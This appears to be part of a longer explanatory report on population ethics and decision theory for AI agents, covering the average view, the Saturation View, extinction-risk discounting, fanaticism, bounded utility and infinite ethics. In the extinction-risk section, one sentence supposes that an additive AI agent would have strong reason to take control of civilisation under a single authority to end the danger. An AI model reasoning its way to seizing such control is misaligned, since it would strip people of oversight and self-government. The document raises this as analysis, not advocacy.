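| Policy | Units each, first generation | Welfare each | Units each, second generation | Welfare each | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conserve | 5 | 1.61 | 5 | 1.61 | 322 |
| Deplete | 8 | 2.08 | 2 | 0.69 | 277 |

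Depletion is better for everyone alive now. It isn't worse for anyone in the second generation, because the people with a welfare of 0.69 would not have existed if the community had conserved, and their lives are worth living. The person-affecting agent therefore depletes. An agent following the total view, the average view or any other rule considered here would conserve.

One can avoid this result by ignoring who people are. Blackorby and colleagues require that two futures are equally good if the same number of people have the same levels of welfare, whoever those people are. A second generation with a welfare of 1.61 is then better than one made up of different people with a welfare of 0.69, which seems right. But this gives up the idea that a better future must be better for someone in particular.

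The simple rule also ignores the misery of people who need not exist, so an agent that follows it would be indifferent about creating someone whose whole life was torture. Many people who share Narveson's intuition therefore accept an asymmetry in which we have no duty to create happy people but must not create miserable ones.

Neutrality about adding happy people is also hard to express as a score. If adding a person with a welfare of 1 is exactly as good as adding nobody, and so is adding the same person with a welfare of 3, then the two additions are equally good, even though the second is better for that person. One way to avoid this is to say that each addition is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as adding nobody. The agent's preferences then fail completeness, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, and no single utility function can represent them.

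## Does giving up additivity remove the pull of large numbers?

An additive agent would accept very large losses now for the sake of a big enough population later. The average view avoids this only if the agent leaves out of the average everyone its choices can't affect. A larger population with the same average welfare then gets the same score. Most people who follow the average view would count the unaffected people too, and there may be a great many of them.

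### A large population that the choice leaves alone

Suppose M people exist whatever the agent does, with an average welfare of m, and the agent adds n people with a welfare of w. The new average is

**(Mm + nw) / (M + n) = m + n(w − m) / (M + n)**

If M is much larger than n, the average changes by almost exactly n(w − m)/M. Since M is the same for every option, the agent ranks its options by n(w − m), which is the score under a critical-level rule with a critical level of m. Adding twice as many people then changes the average by about twice as much.

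In the resource model, an averaging agent with 1,000 units and nobody else to include in its average creates one person. The table shows what it does when other people exist beyond its reach.

| People beyond the agent's reach | Best population if their average is 2 | If it is 0 | If it is −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35 | 116 | 242 |
| 1,000 | 47 | 278 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 355 | 2,185 |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 368 | 2,711 |
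| Critical-level rule with the same level | 50 | 368 | 2,718 |

In the middle column, the average view matches the total view. In the last column, with a million people elsewhere, the agent creates 2,711 people with a welfare of about −1 each. Their lives are not worth living, but they raise the average.

Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove that this happens generally. They also calculate how large the unaffected population must be. Let X and Y be two options, with n_X and n_Y people and critical-level scores S_X and S_Y. If the critical-level rule prefers X, the average view agrees whenever

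**M > (n_X × S_Y − n_Y × S_X) / (S_X − S_Y)**

In one of their examples, ten billion people have a welfare of 1, and the agent can either raise them all to 2 or create new people with a welfare of 1.5. If nobody else exists, the average view favours the first option, however many people the second would create. But suppose the second option would create a trillion people, and other people exist elsewhere with an average welfare of 0. By the formula, the average view favours the second option once there are more than about 3.4 billion people elsewhere.

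Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for other rules. Rules on which extra people matter less and less, up to a limit, also come to act like critical-level rules. Several rules that penalise inequality come to act like rules that give priority to the worse off. The average multiplied by the logarithm of the population has no such limit, but we can check that it also comes to act like a critical-level rule, with a critical level of m(1 − 1/ln M).

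Asheim and Zuber's rank discounting is the exception, and a large unaffected population makes it more extreme. Suppose β is 0.99 and at least 1,135 people elsewhere have a welfare of 100. Under this rule, adding two people at 99 is then better than adding one at 98 and one at 1,000, because the person at 1,000 ranks above so many others that the rule gives that person's welfare almost no weight.

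### How many lives are beyond the agent's reach?

About 10¹¹ humans have ever lived, roughly ten times as many as are alive now. Tarsney and Thomas think past animals add far more to the count. They assume that there are at least 10¹¹ wild mammals at any time and that a tenth of them die each year. Over the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out, that makes 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals. A similar calculation for all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10²⁰.

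A mouse arguably shouldn't count as much as a person. Tarsney and Thomas doubt that giving animals less weight than people is compatible with impartiality, but they try it. Counting each mammal as a fiftieth of a person leaves the equivalent of about 10¹⁶ people. Weighting by both lifespan and the number of neurons in the cortex leaves about 10¹³, still a thousand times the present human population.

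The future could be larger than any of these. Ten billion people at a time for a billion years would make 10¹⁷ lives, and Bostrom has estimated that a civilisation spread across space could support 10⁵² digital lives. But the whole universe is at least a hundred times as large as the part we could ever reach, so if such civilisations are common, at least 99% of them are out of reach. Tarsney and Thomas call this idea speculative and are much less confident in it than in their count of past animals.

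To see how much these numbers matter, they ask what the present generation should give up to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would prevent the future population from existing. They assume ten billion people now with a welfare of 1, 10¹⁷ future people with a welfare of 2, a 50% risk of catastrophe, and an average welfare of 0 in the unaffected population. The table applies their results to a one-in-a-hundred-million reduction in risk.

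| Rule | Unaffected population | Share of present welfare worth giving up |
|---|---|---|
| Average view | none | 0.000002% |
| Average view | 10¹³ | 0.004% |
| Average view | 10²⁰ | 20% |
| Critical-level rule | any size | 20% |

In the second row, the unaffected population is much larger than the present generation but much smaller than the future one. The sacrifice an averaging agent would make then depends on the number of unaffected lives, and making the future larger hardly changes it. That limits the pull of large numbers, but the limit can be very high. With 10²⁰ past vertebrates and 10⁵² future lives, the agent would give up all the welfare of the present generation to reduce the risk by one in 40 billion.

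### Counting only what the agent can affect

The obvious fix is to average only over people the agent's actions could still influence, those in its causal future. This would exclude ancient animals and anyone in unreachable galaxies. Tarsney and Thomas object that it gives up the aim of making the world as a whole better. They also show that it can make an agent's goals conflict with those of its later self.

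Suppose an agent first chooses between creating a person who will live now with a welfare of 0 and one who will live later with a welfare of −1. It then chooses between adding three people with a welfare of 5 each and adding one with a welfare of 6.

If the agent creates the person at 0, that person will be dead by the second choice and will no longer count. The agent will then add the one person at 6, because an average of 6 is better than 5. From the standpoint of the first choice, which counts both people, the average is 3. If it creates the person at −1, that person will still count at the second choice, so the agent will prefer to add the three people at 5, for an average of 3.5. It therefore creates the miserable person to influence its own later decision. Creating the person at 0 and then the three people at 5 would have been better from both standpoints. Tarsney and Thomas note that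 an agent might avoid this by committing to a plan and keeping to it.

Even with the restriction, the unaffected population may still be large. Most present choices will have little effect on how many wild animals live at each level of welfare over the next century. They may change which animals are born, but average welfare doesn't depend on who the animals are. On cautious estimates, the agent can therefore treat 10¹² mammals and 10¹⁴ vertebrates as unaffected.

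### The argument from separability

A large unaffected population makes the number of future people matter to an averaging agent, but the agent does not always favour more people. How much it would give up to protect the future depends on the difference between the average welfare of future people and the average elsewhere. If future people will have a welfare of 2, the agent will make large sacrifices so that they can exist when the average elsewhere is 0, and large sacrifices to prevent them from existing when it is 3.

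Nobody knows what that average is. Tarsney and Thomas suggest that if small animals make up most of the unaffected population, the average is probably close to zero and perhaps slightly negative, since most of those animals die young. If members of advanced civilisations make up most of it, the average could be almost anything.

The strongest practical reason to want a separable rule is that it lets an agent decide whether humanity should continue without knowing how well the ancient Egyptians lived or whether distant galaxies are full of happy people.

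Rivals can also exploit a rule that isn't separable. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that everyone in the Milky Way follows the average view and everyone in the Andromeda galaxy follows the total view. The Andromedans could create vast numbers of small animals with welfare close to zero and send us proof. We would then act almost as if we followed the total view, which is what they want. Tarsney and Thomas don't think this is a weighty objection, since nearly every agent can be exploited in some way.

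The average view also loses much of its advantage over additive rules. If the unaffected population is large enough and its average welfare is zero, the average view ranks adding enough people with lives barely worth living above adding any given number of people with excellent lives. If that average is positive instead, the view can rank adding enough good lives below adding terrible ones. An additive rule of the kind Tarsney and Thomas consider leads to one of these results, while the average view leads to both, depending on who else exists.

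But separability has a drawback too. It prevents a rule from giving weight to how lives compare with one another, such as whether they are equal or all alike.

### The problem of a uniform future

An additive agent that can copy minds would fill the universe with copies of the most efficient one. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by William MacAskill, calls this the Monoculture Problem. MacAskill developed the view with Christian Tarsney.

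The problem doesn't depend on adding up welfare. Suppose a world contains a great variety of excellent lives, some slightly better than others. Raising everyone's welfare to the level of the best life is an improvement by the Pareto principle, because some people are better off and nobody is worse off. If we then replace everyone with copies of the person who had the best life, the number of people at each level of welfare doesn't change, so the new world is just as good on any rule that depends only on those numbers. The uniform world is therefore better than the original, varied one. Every step holds on the average view as well as the total view.

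MacAskill thinks the conclusion is wrong. He imagines a wonderful experience, such as a flash of creative insight, that never happens because some other experience is very slightly better and fills the whole universe instead. He also points out that most people offered an extremely long life would choose many wonderful experiences over endless repetition of the best one, even if they were guaranteed never to get bored.

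### How the Saturation View works

On the Saturation View, a life or experience adds less value the more similar ones there are. The formal version starts from a space of types, in which similar types are close together. Each life or experience with positive welfare adds "intensity" at its own point in the space, and less at points further away:

**intensity at point s = Σ over lives i [ welfare of i × κ(distance from i to s / reach of i) ]**

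The function κ is 1 at distance zero and falls to 0 at the edge of the life's reach. A second function, φ, turns intensity into value with diminishing returns. It starts at 0 and approaches 1 without getting there. The score of a world is then

**score = ∫ C(s) × φ(positive intensity at s) ds − ∫ C(s) × φ(negative intensity at s) ds**

where negative intensity comes from suffering in the same way. C(s) is the most value that point s can contribute, and its total over the whole space is finite. A world's score therefore has an upper and a lower limit, however many people it contains.

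A small example needs only two types of life, A and B, which are too different to share any intensity. In the resource model, let A have a welfare of ln c and B a welfare of 0.9 × ln c, so that B gets slightly less from the same resources. If S_A and S_B are the total welfare of each type and K is a constant, let

**score = S_A / (S_A + K) + S_B / (S_B + K)**

K is the total welfare at which a type reaches half its maximum value. Everyone still gets 2.72 units, because that produces the most welfare within each type, so 1,000 units support 368 people in every case.

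| Rule | Lives beyond the agent's reach | People of type A | People of type B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | any | 368 | 0 |
| Saturation, K = 100 | none | 182 | 186 |
| Saturation, K = 100,000 | none | 368 | 0 |
| Saturation, K = 100 | 400 of type A, with a welfare of 1 each | 0 | 368 |

In the second row, the mixed population scores 1.27, while 368 people of type A would score 0.79. The agent gives up some welfare for variety, but it still places some value on copies.

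The third row shows what Forethought calls soft saturation. When K is very large, 368 people are too few for diminishing returns to matter, and the agent acts exactly as it would on the total view. Forethought prefers versions like this, in which it might take trillions of trillions of trillions of copies to get halfway to the limit for one type. On those versions, the pull of large numbers stays almost as strong as on the total view until the future is extraordinarily full. The agent may even have more uses for distant galaxies, because it has so many types of life to create.

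The upper limit is meant to stop tiny chances of enormous gains from determining every choice. In the example, no world can score more than 2, so an agent that can be sure of 1.27 will refuse any gamble with less than a 64% chance of a better world and an empty world otherwise, however large the prize. Diminishing returns alone would not ensure this, because if the score rose with the logarithm of welfare, a large enough prize could still outweigh any chance of failure.

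The limit alone doesn't avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. In the two-type example, enough people with a welfare of 0.01 could bring both types close to their maximum and exceed the score of 1.27. Forethought therefore adds a condition, low-welfare confinement, under which lives or experiences barely worth having can realise only part of the value in the space.

A toy version in the draft has nine types of experience in a three-by-three grid, and each type adds at most 1 to the score. Experiences barely worth having can only belong to the central type and don't affect its neighbours, so however many there are, they can't score more than 1 in total. Copies of a single better type can affect neighbouring types and approach a score of 6, while a varied world can approach 9. A large, varied population with high welfare is therefore better than any number of experiences barely worth having.

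### Lives far away

The last row of the table shows the drawback of giving up additivity. The agent creates nobody of type A because 400 such people live in a place it can never reach. If it didn't know about them, it would choose a different population.

Forethought accepts that the view isn't separable, since variety depends on how lives compare. But it argues that the view violates separability less often than its rivals do. If each life reaches only a tiny part of the space, the Egyptians matter only to decisions about very similar lives, and aliens quite unlike us don't matter to our decisions at all. Forethought adds that if trillions of exact copies of an Egyptian society already existed, it would seem natural to prefer creating something new.

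In a comment on MacAskill's forum post *The Saturation View* (2026), Tobias Häberli argues that the problem returns in large enough worlds, because another deeply happy and meaningful life adds almost no value if enough similar lives exist elsewhere. He thinks it is fair to judge the Saturation View by such cases, since the Repugnant Conclusion also depends on enormous populations. He also objects that the value of what we do would depend on facts about distant aliens that we probably can't find out.

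In his follow-up to *The Saturation View*, MacAskill defends letting the value of an experience depend on other lives by treating all beings as parts of one collective person. What has already happened in my life can affect how much another experience would add to it, and on this approach, other people's experiences can also affect how much it adds. This explains why someone might accept the dependence, but it doesn't help an agent find out what distant lives are like.

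Elliott Thornley objects that moving from the uniform world to the varied one makes somebody worse off and benefits nobody. MacAskill gives a similar reply here, that variety is a feature of the whole, and adds that Thornley's principle would also rule out any value in nature or art beyond what they do for people. Someone who chooses a varied life likewise accepts some moments that are less good than the best one.

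Readers question that comparison. Paolo Lammens, another commenter on MacAskill's post, thinks we can't really imagine an experience that never becomes boring, so we count the benefit of variety twice. A commenter on *the saturation view some responses* would choose the better of two experiences even if they had already had it, as long as they didn't remember it. For people who share that preference, the uniform future may not be a problem.

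### Suffering that hardly counts

If suffering also has diminishing returns, more of it matters less when there is already a lot. Suppose that, in the two-type example with K = 100, so many people of type A are suffering that their combined welfare is −10,000. Adding the first happy person of type B, with a welfare of 1, raises the score by 1/101, or about 0.0099. Adding more suffering people of type A, however many there are, lowers it by less than that. So the agent would accept any number of additional tortured lives in return for one mildly happy person.

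Forethought calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and considers the view's treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against it. It responds that any rule with a lower limit has a similar problem when combined with expected utility. Suppose the universe is equally likely to be otherwise empty or to already contain enormous suffering. An agent following such a rule can then do best by accepting a plan that creates one life barely worth living in the first case and a trillion suffering lives in the second.

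One could instead add up suffering without limit while keeping the limit on happiness, but then a tiny chance of vast suffering could outweigh the best possible future. Limiting how bad a world can be, but setting that limit at an extremely bad level, would make it rare for further suffering to count for little, though it could still happen.

The problem may affect farmed animals as well as imaginary hells. A commenter on *the saturation view some responses* suggests that these animals' suffering would count for less than people often assume, because animals have less varied inner lives than humans. This depends on how many similar experiences there must be before each additional one counts for less. If it takes trillions of trillions, even today's farms may produce far too few.

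Another objection is that, on this view, a varied hell would be worse than a uniform one with the same total suffering, which many people find implausible. MacAskill has mixed intuitions about this and suggests that all suffering could belong to a single type, which would make the two hells equally bad. But then every kind of suffering would count for less once there was enough of any other kind, so the problem of added suffering counting for too little could become more widespread.

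### Who decides which lives are alike?

The view's conclusions depend on how things are divided into types, and there is no agreed way to divide them. If each small difference creates a new type, the agent could fill the universe with nearly identical lives and count them as varied. If the types are very broad, it might run out of valuable things to create too soon.

Lammens objects in particular to low-welfare confinement. He sees no reason why lives barely worth living couldn't be more varied than excellent ones, and calls the condition an ad hoc patch for avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion. Forethought defends the condition by arguing that the map expresses our values, so we may draw it to fit our considered judgements, including the judgement that the Repugnant Conclusion is false. It also argues that some experiences, such as creative insight, don't come in forms that are barely worth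 having.

If we rely on the first defence, the view can't count as independent evidence against the Repugnant Conclusion, because the judgement against that conclusion helped to shape the map. The second defence works better for single experiences than for whole lives. A life can contain every kind of joy and still have enough misery to make it barely worth living overall, so a population of such lives could have any degree of variety.

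MacAskill leans towards applying the view to experiences. He accepts that enough of these "rollercoaster" lives could then be better than a population of excellent ones, and he doesn't find that repugnant. A drawback of applying the view to whole lives instead is that the agent would sometimes give a small benefit to someone with an unusual life rather than a larger one to someone worse off whose life resembled many others.

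## What happens when the future is uncertain or endless?

So far, the agent has mostly added up utility as if it knew how long the future would last. But civilisation may end before a plan's benefits arrive, and later events may undo what the plan achieves.

### Extinction risk works like a discount

Suppose civilisation faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century, and each century it completes has a value of v. It completes i centuries with probability (1 − r)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is

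**v × [ (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … ] = v × (1 − r)/r**

If the risk of extinction each century is r = 1%, the expected future is 99 completed centuries, or 100 counting the century in which extinction happens. At a risk of 20%, it is only four completed centuries. The factor 1 − r, the chance of surviving each century, has the same effect as a discount factor, even though the agent cares about every century equally. David Thorstad works through this model in *High risk, low reward*, taking it from the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six.

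Unlike a discount rate, the risk can be reduced by the agent. In this model, the value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on how large the risk is. Cutting it by a fraction f raises the probability of surviving the century by f × r. Survival secures this century and the expected future after it, which together are worth v/r, so the cut is worth fv. Removing the whole risk for one century is therefore worth one century, whether the risk was 1% or 20%, because a higher risk also shortens the expected future being protected.

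The future is worth far more if the danger is temporary. The table gives the expected number of completed centuries when the risk eventually falls to one in 100,000 per century.

| Risk per century at first | Risk never falls | Falls after 50 centuries | Falls after 10 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | about 60,500 | about 90,400 |
| 20% | 4 | 5.4 | about 10,700 |

Safety work today also becomes more valuable, provided the dangerous period is short. Suppose the risk starts at 20% a century and later falls to one in 10,000. Thorstad calculates that cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries if the danger lasts for two centuries, but only a tenth of a century if it lasts for 50 centuries. He argues by analogy that someone with a 20% chance of dying each day should do all she can to survive if the danger lasts only a weekend, but would do better to enjoy the time she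 has if it lasts a year.

Researchers disagree about whether the risk will fall. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, quotes Ord's argument that the present level of risk is unsustainable, so this period will probably last no more than a few centuries "one way or another". However, it could end in extinction rather than safety. Thorstad points out that people who think the risk is high usually blame new technology, and future technology will be more powerful. He examines an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which richer societies spend more on safety until the risk almost disappears. The model assumes that consumption causes the risk, but the dangers that worry people most come from technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a device that can deflect asteroids away from the Earth could also send one towards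 it.

Thorstad leaves aside the argument that advanced AI might end the danger by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage it. If an additive agent believed it could do this, ending the danger would give it a much stronger reason to take control than managing births would.

### What published estimates leave out

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that well-known estimates of the future's value neglect continuing risk. In 2013, Bostrom calculated that the Earth could support 10¹⁶ more lives over the next billion years. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save a hundred million lives in expectation. Thorstad replies that this calculation works only if "the risk" means the total risk over the whole billion years. To have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that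 long, civilisation would need a risk below about two in a million per century, which is roughly a hundred thousand times lower than many estimates for this century.

Another calculation concerns a $250 billion programme that would reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years. One version of their model put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad adds the other risks that humanity faces:

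| Other assumptions | Total risk of 1% a century | Total risk of 20% a century |
|---|---|---|
| Programme reduces biological risk in every century | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 |
| Programme reduces it only in this century | $1,800 to $5,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |

For comparison, he puts the cost of the best global health programmes at about $100 per year of life.

These corrections are large, but they assume that the agent knows the risk. An agent that is unsure must average the possible futures, which gives a very different answer from averaging the risks. Suppose it gives a 99% probability to a permanent risk of 20% a century and a 1% probability to a permanent risk of one in a million. Its average estimate of the risk is 19.8%, which would imply about four more centuries. But the expected future is 0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 999,999, or about 10,000 centuries, almost all of which comes from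 the unlikely low-risk case. Thorstad's criticism therefore weakens the case for safety work much more for someone who is certain that the risk will stay high than for someone who only thinks it probable.

### How quickly influence fades

Even in a long future, the effects of what the agent does now may not last. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney studies plans meant to make a lasting difference. Such a plan keeps doing good only while the world stays in the better state and would otherwise have stayed in the worse one. Tarsney calls events that end the difference "exogenous nullifying events". For example, an asteroid might destroy a civilisation that earlier work had saved from a pandemic, or a reform won today might have happened anyway a century later.

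In the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, his example compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would add 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on preventing pandemics might avert an existential catastrophe. How good the research looks depends on how long the difference it makes would last and how much value each later year would contain.

Let q be the yearly rate of nullifying events, so that the difference lasts at least t years with probability e^(−qt). Tarsney considers a civilisation that stays on Earth at a constant size, and another that spreads through space in all directions, so that its resources grow roughly with the cube of time. Leaving out his other details, we can add up the expected value over all future years:

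**constant value: proportional to 1/q**

**value growing with the cube of time: proportional to 6/q⁴**

If influence fades ten times more slowly, the payoff is ten times larger for the civilisation on Earth and 10,000 times larger for the expanding one. In the expanding case, the slower rate accounts for 99% of the expected payoff even if the agent gives it a probability of only 1%.

Tarsney deliberately chooses empirical assumptions unfavourable to long-term plans, and finds that those plans still do well if the aim is simply to maximise expected value. But on some plausible views of the world, they do well mainly because of very small probabilities of astronomical payoffs.

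### When tiny chances decide

An agent that maximizes expected total utility will take a gamble with any chance of success, however small, if success would produce enough utility. Suppose it can create 10¹⁰ good lives for certain, or take a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of creating 10³⁵. The gamble's expected number of lives is 10¹⁵, a hundred thousand times the certain number, so the agent takes the gamble even though it will almost certainly create no lives.

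In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show that such choices are hard to avoid without accepting something else that seems wrong. They imagine someone on her deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years with probability 0.999, then for one worth a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 exchanges, she has less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving the night.

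Every theory of how to value such prospects must have at least one of these properties:

- Recklessness: for any finite payoff, and any probability above zero, some larger finite payoff at that probability is better than the original payoff for certain.
- Timidity: however strictly we define a slight fall in probability, there are cases where no increase in a payoff can make up for one.
- Non-transitivity: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

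If a theory isn't timid, a larger prize can always make up for a slightly lower probability. Repeating this trade can bring the probability down to any level above zero in a finite number of steps. If the theory is also transitive, the last prospect is better than the first, which makes the theory reckless. The additive agent is reckless about creating good lives because it always counts twice as many lives as twice as valuable.

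Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues for recklessness, which he calls fanaticism, without assuming that expected value is the right guide. He doubts our intuitions about small probabilities. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a false-positive rate of one in a hundred as when the rate was one in a million.

He argues mainly from what we must accept if we reject fanaticism. Either the ranking of two gambles can change when all their payoffs grow in the same proportion, or there is a sharp break between two almost equal probabilities, so that a trivial benefit with a probability just above the break is better than any benefit, however large, with a probability just below it. He also argues that those who reject fanaticism may face a version of the Egyptology objection when they rank gambles.

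One objection to following expected value is that long shots rarely succeed within one lifetime. Wilkinson replies that many agents make moral choices, and if all of them follow expected value, even fanatical choices will eventually succeed. This reply is less helpful for the agent considered here. At odds of 1 in 10²⁰, a single success would take about 10²⁰ independent attempts on average, and an agent that controlled all of civilisation's resources might get only one attempt.

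Recklessness also causes trouble within decision theory. The St Petersburg gamble gives a 1/2 chance of 2 units of utility, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Its expected utility is infinite, so it is better than any payoff it could produce. An agent holding one such gamble would rather have a fresh one however the first turns out, even though the two were equally good at the start. Beckstead and Thomas show that any reckless theory faces a similar problem, even one that doesn't use expected utility, if it is transitive and never ranks a gamble below another that does no better in any circumstances.

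### What a bound gains and what it costs

A bounded utility function has scores that never go above a fixed limit. Let S be the total number of good lives, and let the score be S/(S + K), the curve from the two-type example of the Saturation View, which has a limit of 1 and is halfway there at K lives. It gives these scores to the original choice:

| Utility function | 10¹⁰ lives for certain | 1 in 10²⁰ chance of 10³⁵ lives | Choice |
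|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁵ | Gamble |
| Bounded, K = 10¹⁰ | 0.5 | 10⁻²⁰ | Certain lives |
| Bounded, K = 10⁴⁰ | 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻²⁵ | Gamble |

The choice changes when K is about 10³⁰. A bound that is too high leaves the agent reckless about every gamble it is likely to face, but one low enough to affect its choices makes it very cautious. With K = 10¹⁰ and a trillion good lives already secure, the agent would refuse a 98% chance of any larger number of good lives if failure meant nobody would exist.

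The agent's ranking of gambles also depends on how many lives are at stake. At K = 10¹⁰, it prefers a 90% chance of two lives to one life for certain, but it prefers 10¹¹ lives for certain to a 90% chance of twice as many. Wilkinson objects to this change in ranking, which is hard to justify for anyone who thinks the trillionth good life is worth as much as the first.

Beckstead and Thomas give a stranger example, a choice between two gambles on a coin toss. In option A, heads brings 10¹⁰ happy years and tails brings an hour of misery. In option B, heads brings 10⁸⁰ happy years and tails brings an hour and one second of misery. If 10¹⁰ happy years are already close to the limit on utility, A is better, because the extra second of misery matters more than all the extra happy years.

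Unlikely possibilities can still determine what an agent with bounded utility chooses. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose history, on all the evidence, has been wonderful. If the evidence is right, utility is already near its limit, and helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. Given a slight chance that past generations hid a terrible history, the agent may do better to choose an action that helps only a few people, and only if the history was terrible.

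Lives beyond the agent's reach can also affect its choice. With K = 10¹⁰, suppose the agent learns that 10³¹ good lives exist in distant galaxies. It then takes the gamble on 10³⁵ lives, because both options would add so little to its score that the curve is almost straight between 10¹⁰ and 10³⁰ extra lives. An exponential curve, 1 − e^(−S/K), avoids this because a known number of distant lives shrinks every gain by the same factor. But Beckstead and Thomas's general argument still applies to that curve. In their case, the distant lives exist only if the same chance event occurs that makes the agent's plan succeed.

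Ignoring small probabilities is no easier. Almost any outcome is improbable if we describe it in enough detail, so an agent that ignored every improbable outcome might have nothing left to consider. Beckstead and Thomas improve the rule so that the agent ignores only the best and worst extremes of each gamble, except to break ties. But then a chance of creating one life, with a probability just above the cut-off, would be better than a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability a few trillionths of a per cent lower, just below the cut-off.

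### When the sum is infinite

An endless future doesn't by itself make the total infinite, as the resource model showed, but the agent can't rule out an endless supply of resources. Wilkinson's example of a long shot is donating $2,000 to research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that might allow minds to survive forever if the universe has the right structure. The same money would certainly prevent one death from malaria.

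A reckless agent prefers research that might bring an infinite payoff, however unlikely it is to succeed. Such an agent already prefers a tiny chance of some enormous finite payoff to any modest certain one, and an infinite payoff is better still. Beckstead and Thomas call this "infinity obsession". If every available plan has some chance of an infinite payoff, all the expected totals are infinite and the agent can't use them to choose. It could instead maximise the probability of an infinite payoff, but it would then sacrifice any finite number of people to raise that probability slightly.

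According to Bostrom's *Infinite Ethics* (2011), cosmology suggests that the universe may already contain infinitely many happy and unhappy people. A finite change doesn't alter an infinite total of happiness or misery, so an agent that compares totals has no reason to prefer one action to another. Bostrom finds that the proposed fixes work only partly and have serious side effects, including fanaticism. A bounded score doesn't help if it depends on the total number of good lives in the universe, because it would already be at its limit.

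The overtaking test, which compares running totals from some date onwards, solves part of the problem. Saving one life keeps the running total permanently higher, so it counts as an improvement even in an endless world. But the test conflicts with treating all people alike. Suppose one person lives in each period, and the same people exist in both worlds:

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
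| World X | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | … |
| World Y | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | … |

World X has the higher running total from the second period onwards. It is also better for persons 2, 5, 8 and so on, and worse for nobody. But both worlds have infinitely many people with a welfare of 1 and infinitely many with a welfare of 0, so we could match each person in X with one person in Y who has the same welfare, with nobody left over. If only the number of people at each level matters, the two worlds are equally good. No rule can be consistent with both this principle and the principle that a world is better whenever it is better for some people and worse for none.

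The overtaking test treats people alike when only finitely many of them change places, since the running totals eventually become equal again. With infinitely many changes, it can favour earlier welfare. It ranks the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, … above 0, 1, 0, 1, …, although the second sequence only postpones the first by one period. An agent that used this test after rejecting discounting because dates shouldn't matter would still be ranking these sequences by when welfare occurs.

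Adding up utility person by person can also give the opposite answer to adding it up day by day. Imagine infinitely many immortal people, all miserable at first. On day 1 the first person becomes happy forever, on day 2 the second does, and so on. On any given day, finitely many people are happy and infinitely many are miserable, so the world looks terrible every day. Yet each person has a finite period of misery followed by endless happiness. In *Infinite Aggregation* (2021), Wilkinson argues for comparing worlds by regions of space and time, partly because comparing them person by person leaves too many realistic cases unranked. Under his approach, however, one world can rank below another even though everyone in it has a better life.

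Amanda Askell's dissertation, *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, keeps the principle that one world is better than another if it is better for some people and worse for none. Together with a few conditions about exchanging one population for another, this principle implies that many infinite worlds can't be compared. No single utility function can represent preferences that leave some worlds incomparable, as is also the case with neutrality about adding happy people.

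### Choosing a horizon, a bound and a risk estimate

A designer can avoid infinite sums by giving the agent a finite horizon, but this changes its behaviour in ordinary cases too. Suppose the agent can choose one of three plans. Plan A creates 10¹⁰ good lives now. Plan B creates 10¹² in 5,000 years, if civilisation survives until then. Plan C gives a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of 10³⁵ lives at that date, again only if civilisation survives. All the lives are equally good, and no others count.

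| Horizon | Utility | Extinction risk per century | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Additive | 1% | C |
| Unlimited | Additive | 20% | C, narrowly |
| Unlimited | Bounded, K = 10¹⁰ | 1% | B |
| Unlimited | Bounded, K = 10¹⁰ | 20% | A |
| 10 centuries | Additive or bounded | Either | A |

These agents agree about how good each life is. The bound stops the agent from taking the gamble in Plan C, but it doesn't protect people alive now from a sacrifice whose benefit is certain. If the agent knows what each plan will lead to, a bounded score that rises with the total number of good lives ranks the plans exactly as the additive score does. A short horizon removes the reason for such sacrifices, but an agent with a short horizon would use up everything before its final date and leave nothing for anyone who came later.

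The designer can fix the horizon and the bound, but the risk estimate should change with the evidence. A bounded agent that chooses Plan A because it expects a 20% risk in every century will switch to Plan B if it learns that the risk is 1%, or finds a way to reduce it to 1%.

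## Do AI systems weigh the future this way, and should they be built to?

The behaviour of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, comes from training on text, and then on tasks and ratings of their answers. Nobody writes a utility function for them, so researchers have to study what they do to find out whether they resemble additive agents.

### Long tasks and distant aims

Researchers could test whether an AI system would give up anything for people who will live in a thousand years by offering it choices in which helping them isn't part of its task and means giving something up now. The system's ability to work alone for a week is no evidence that it would make that sacrifice.

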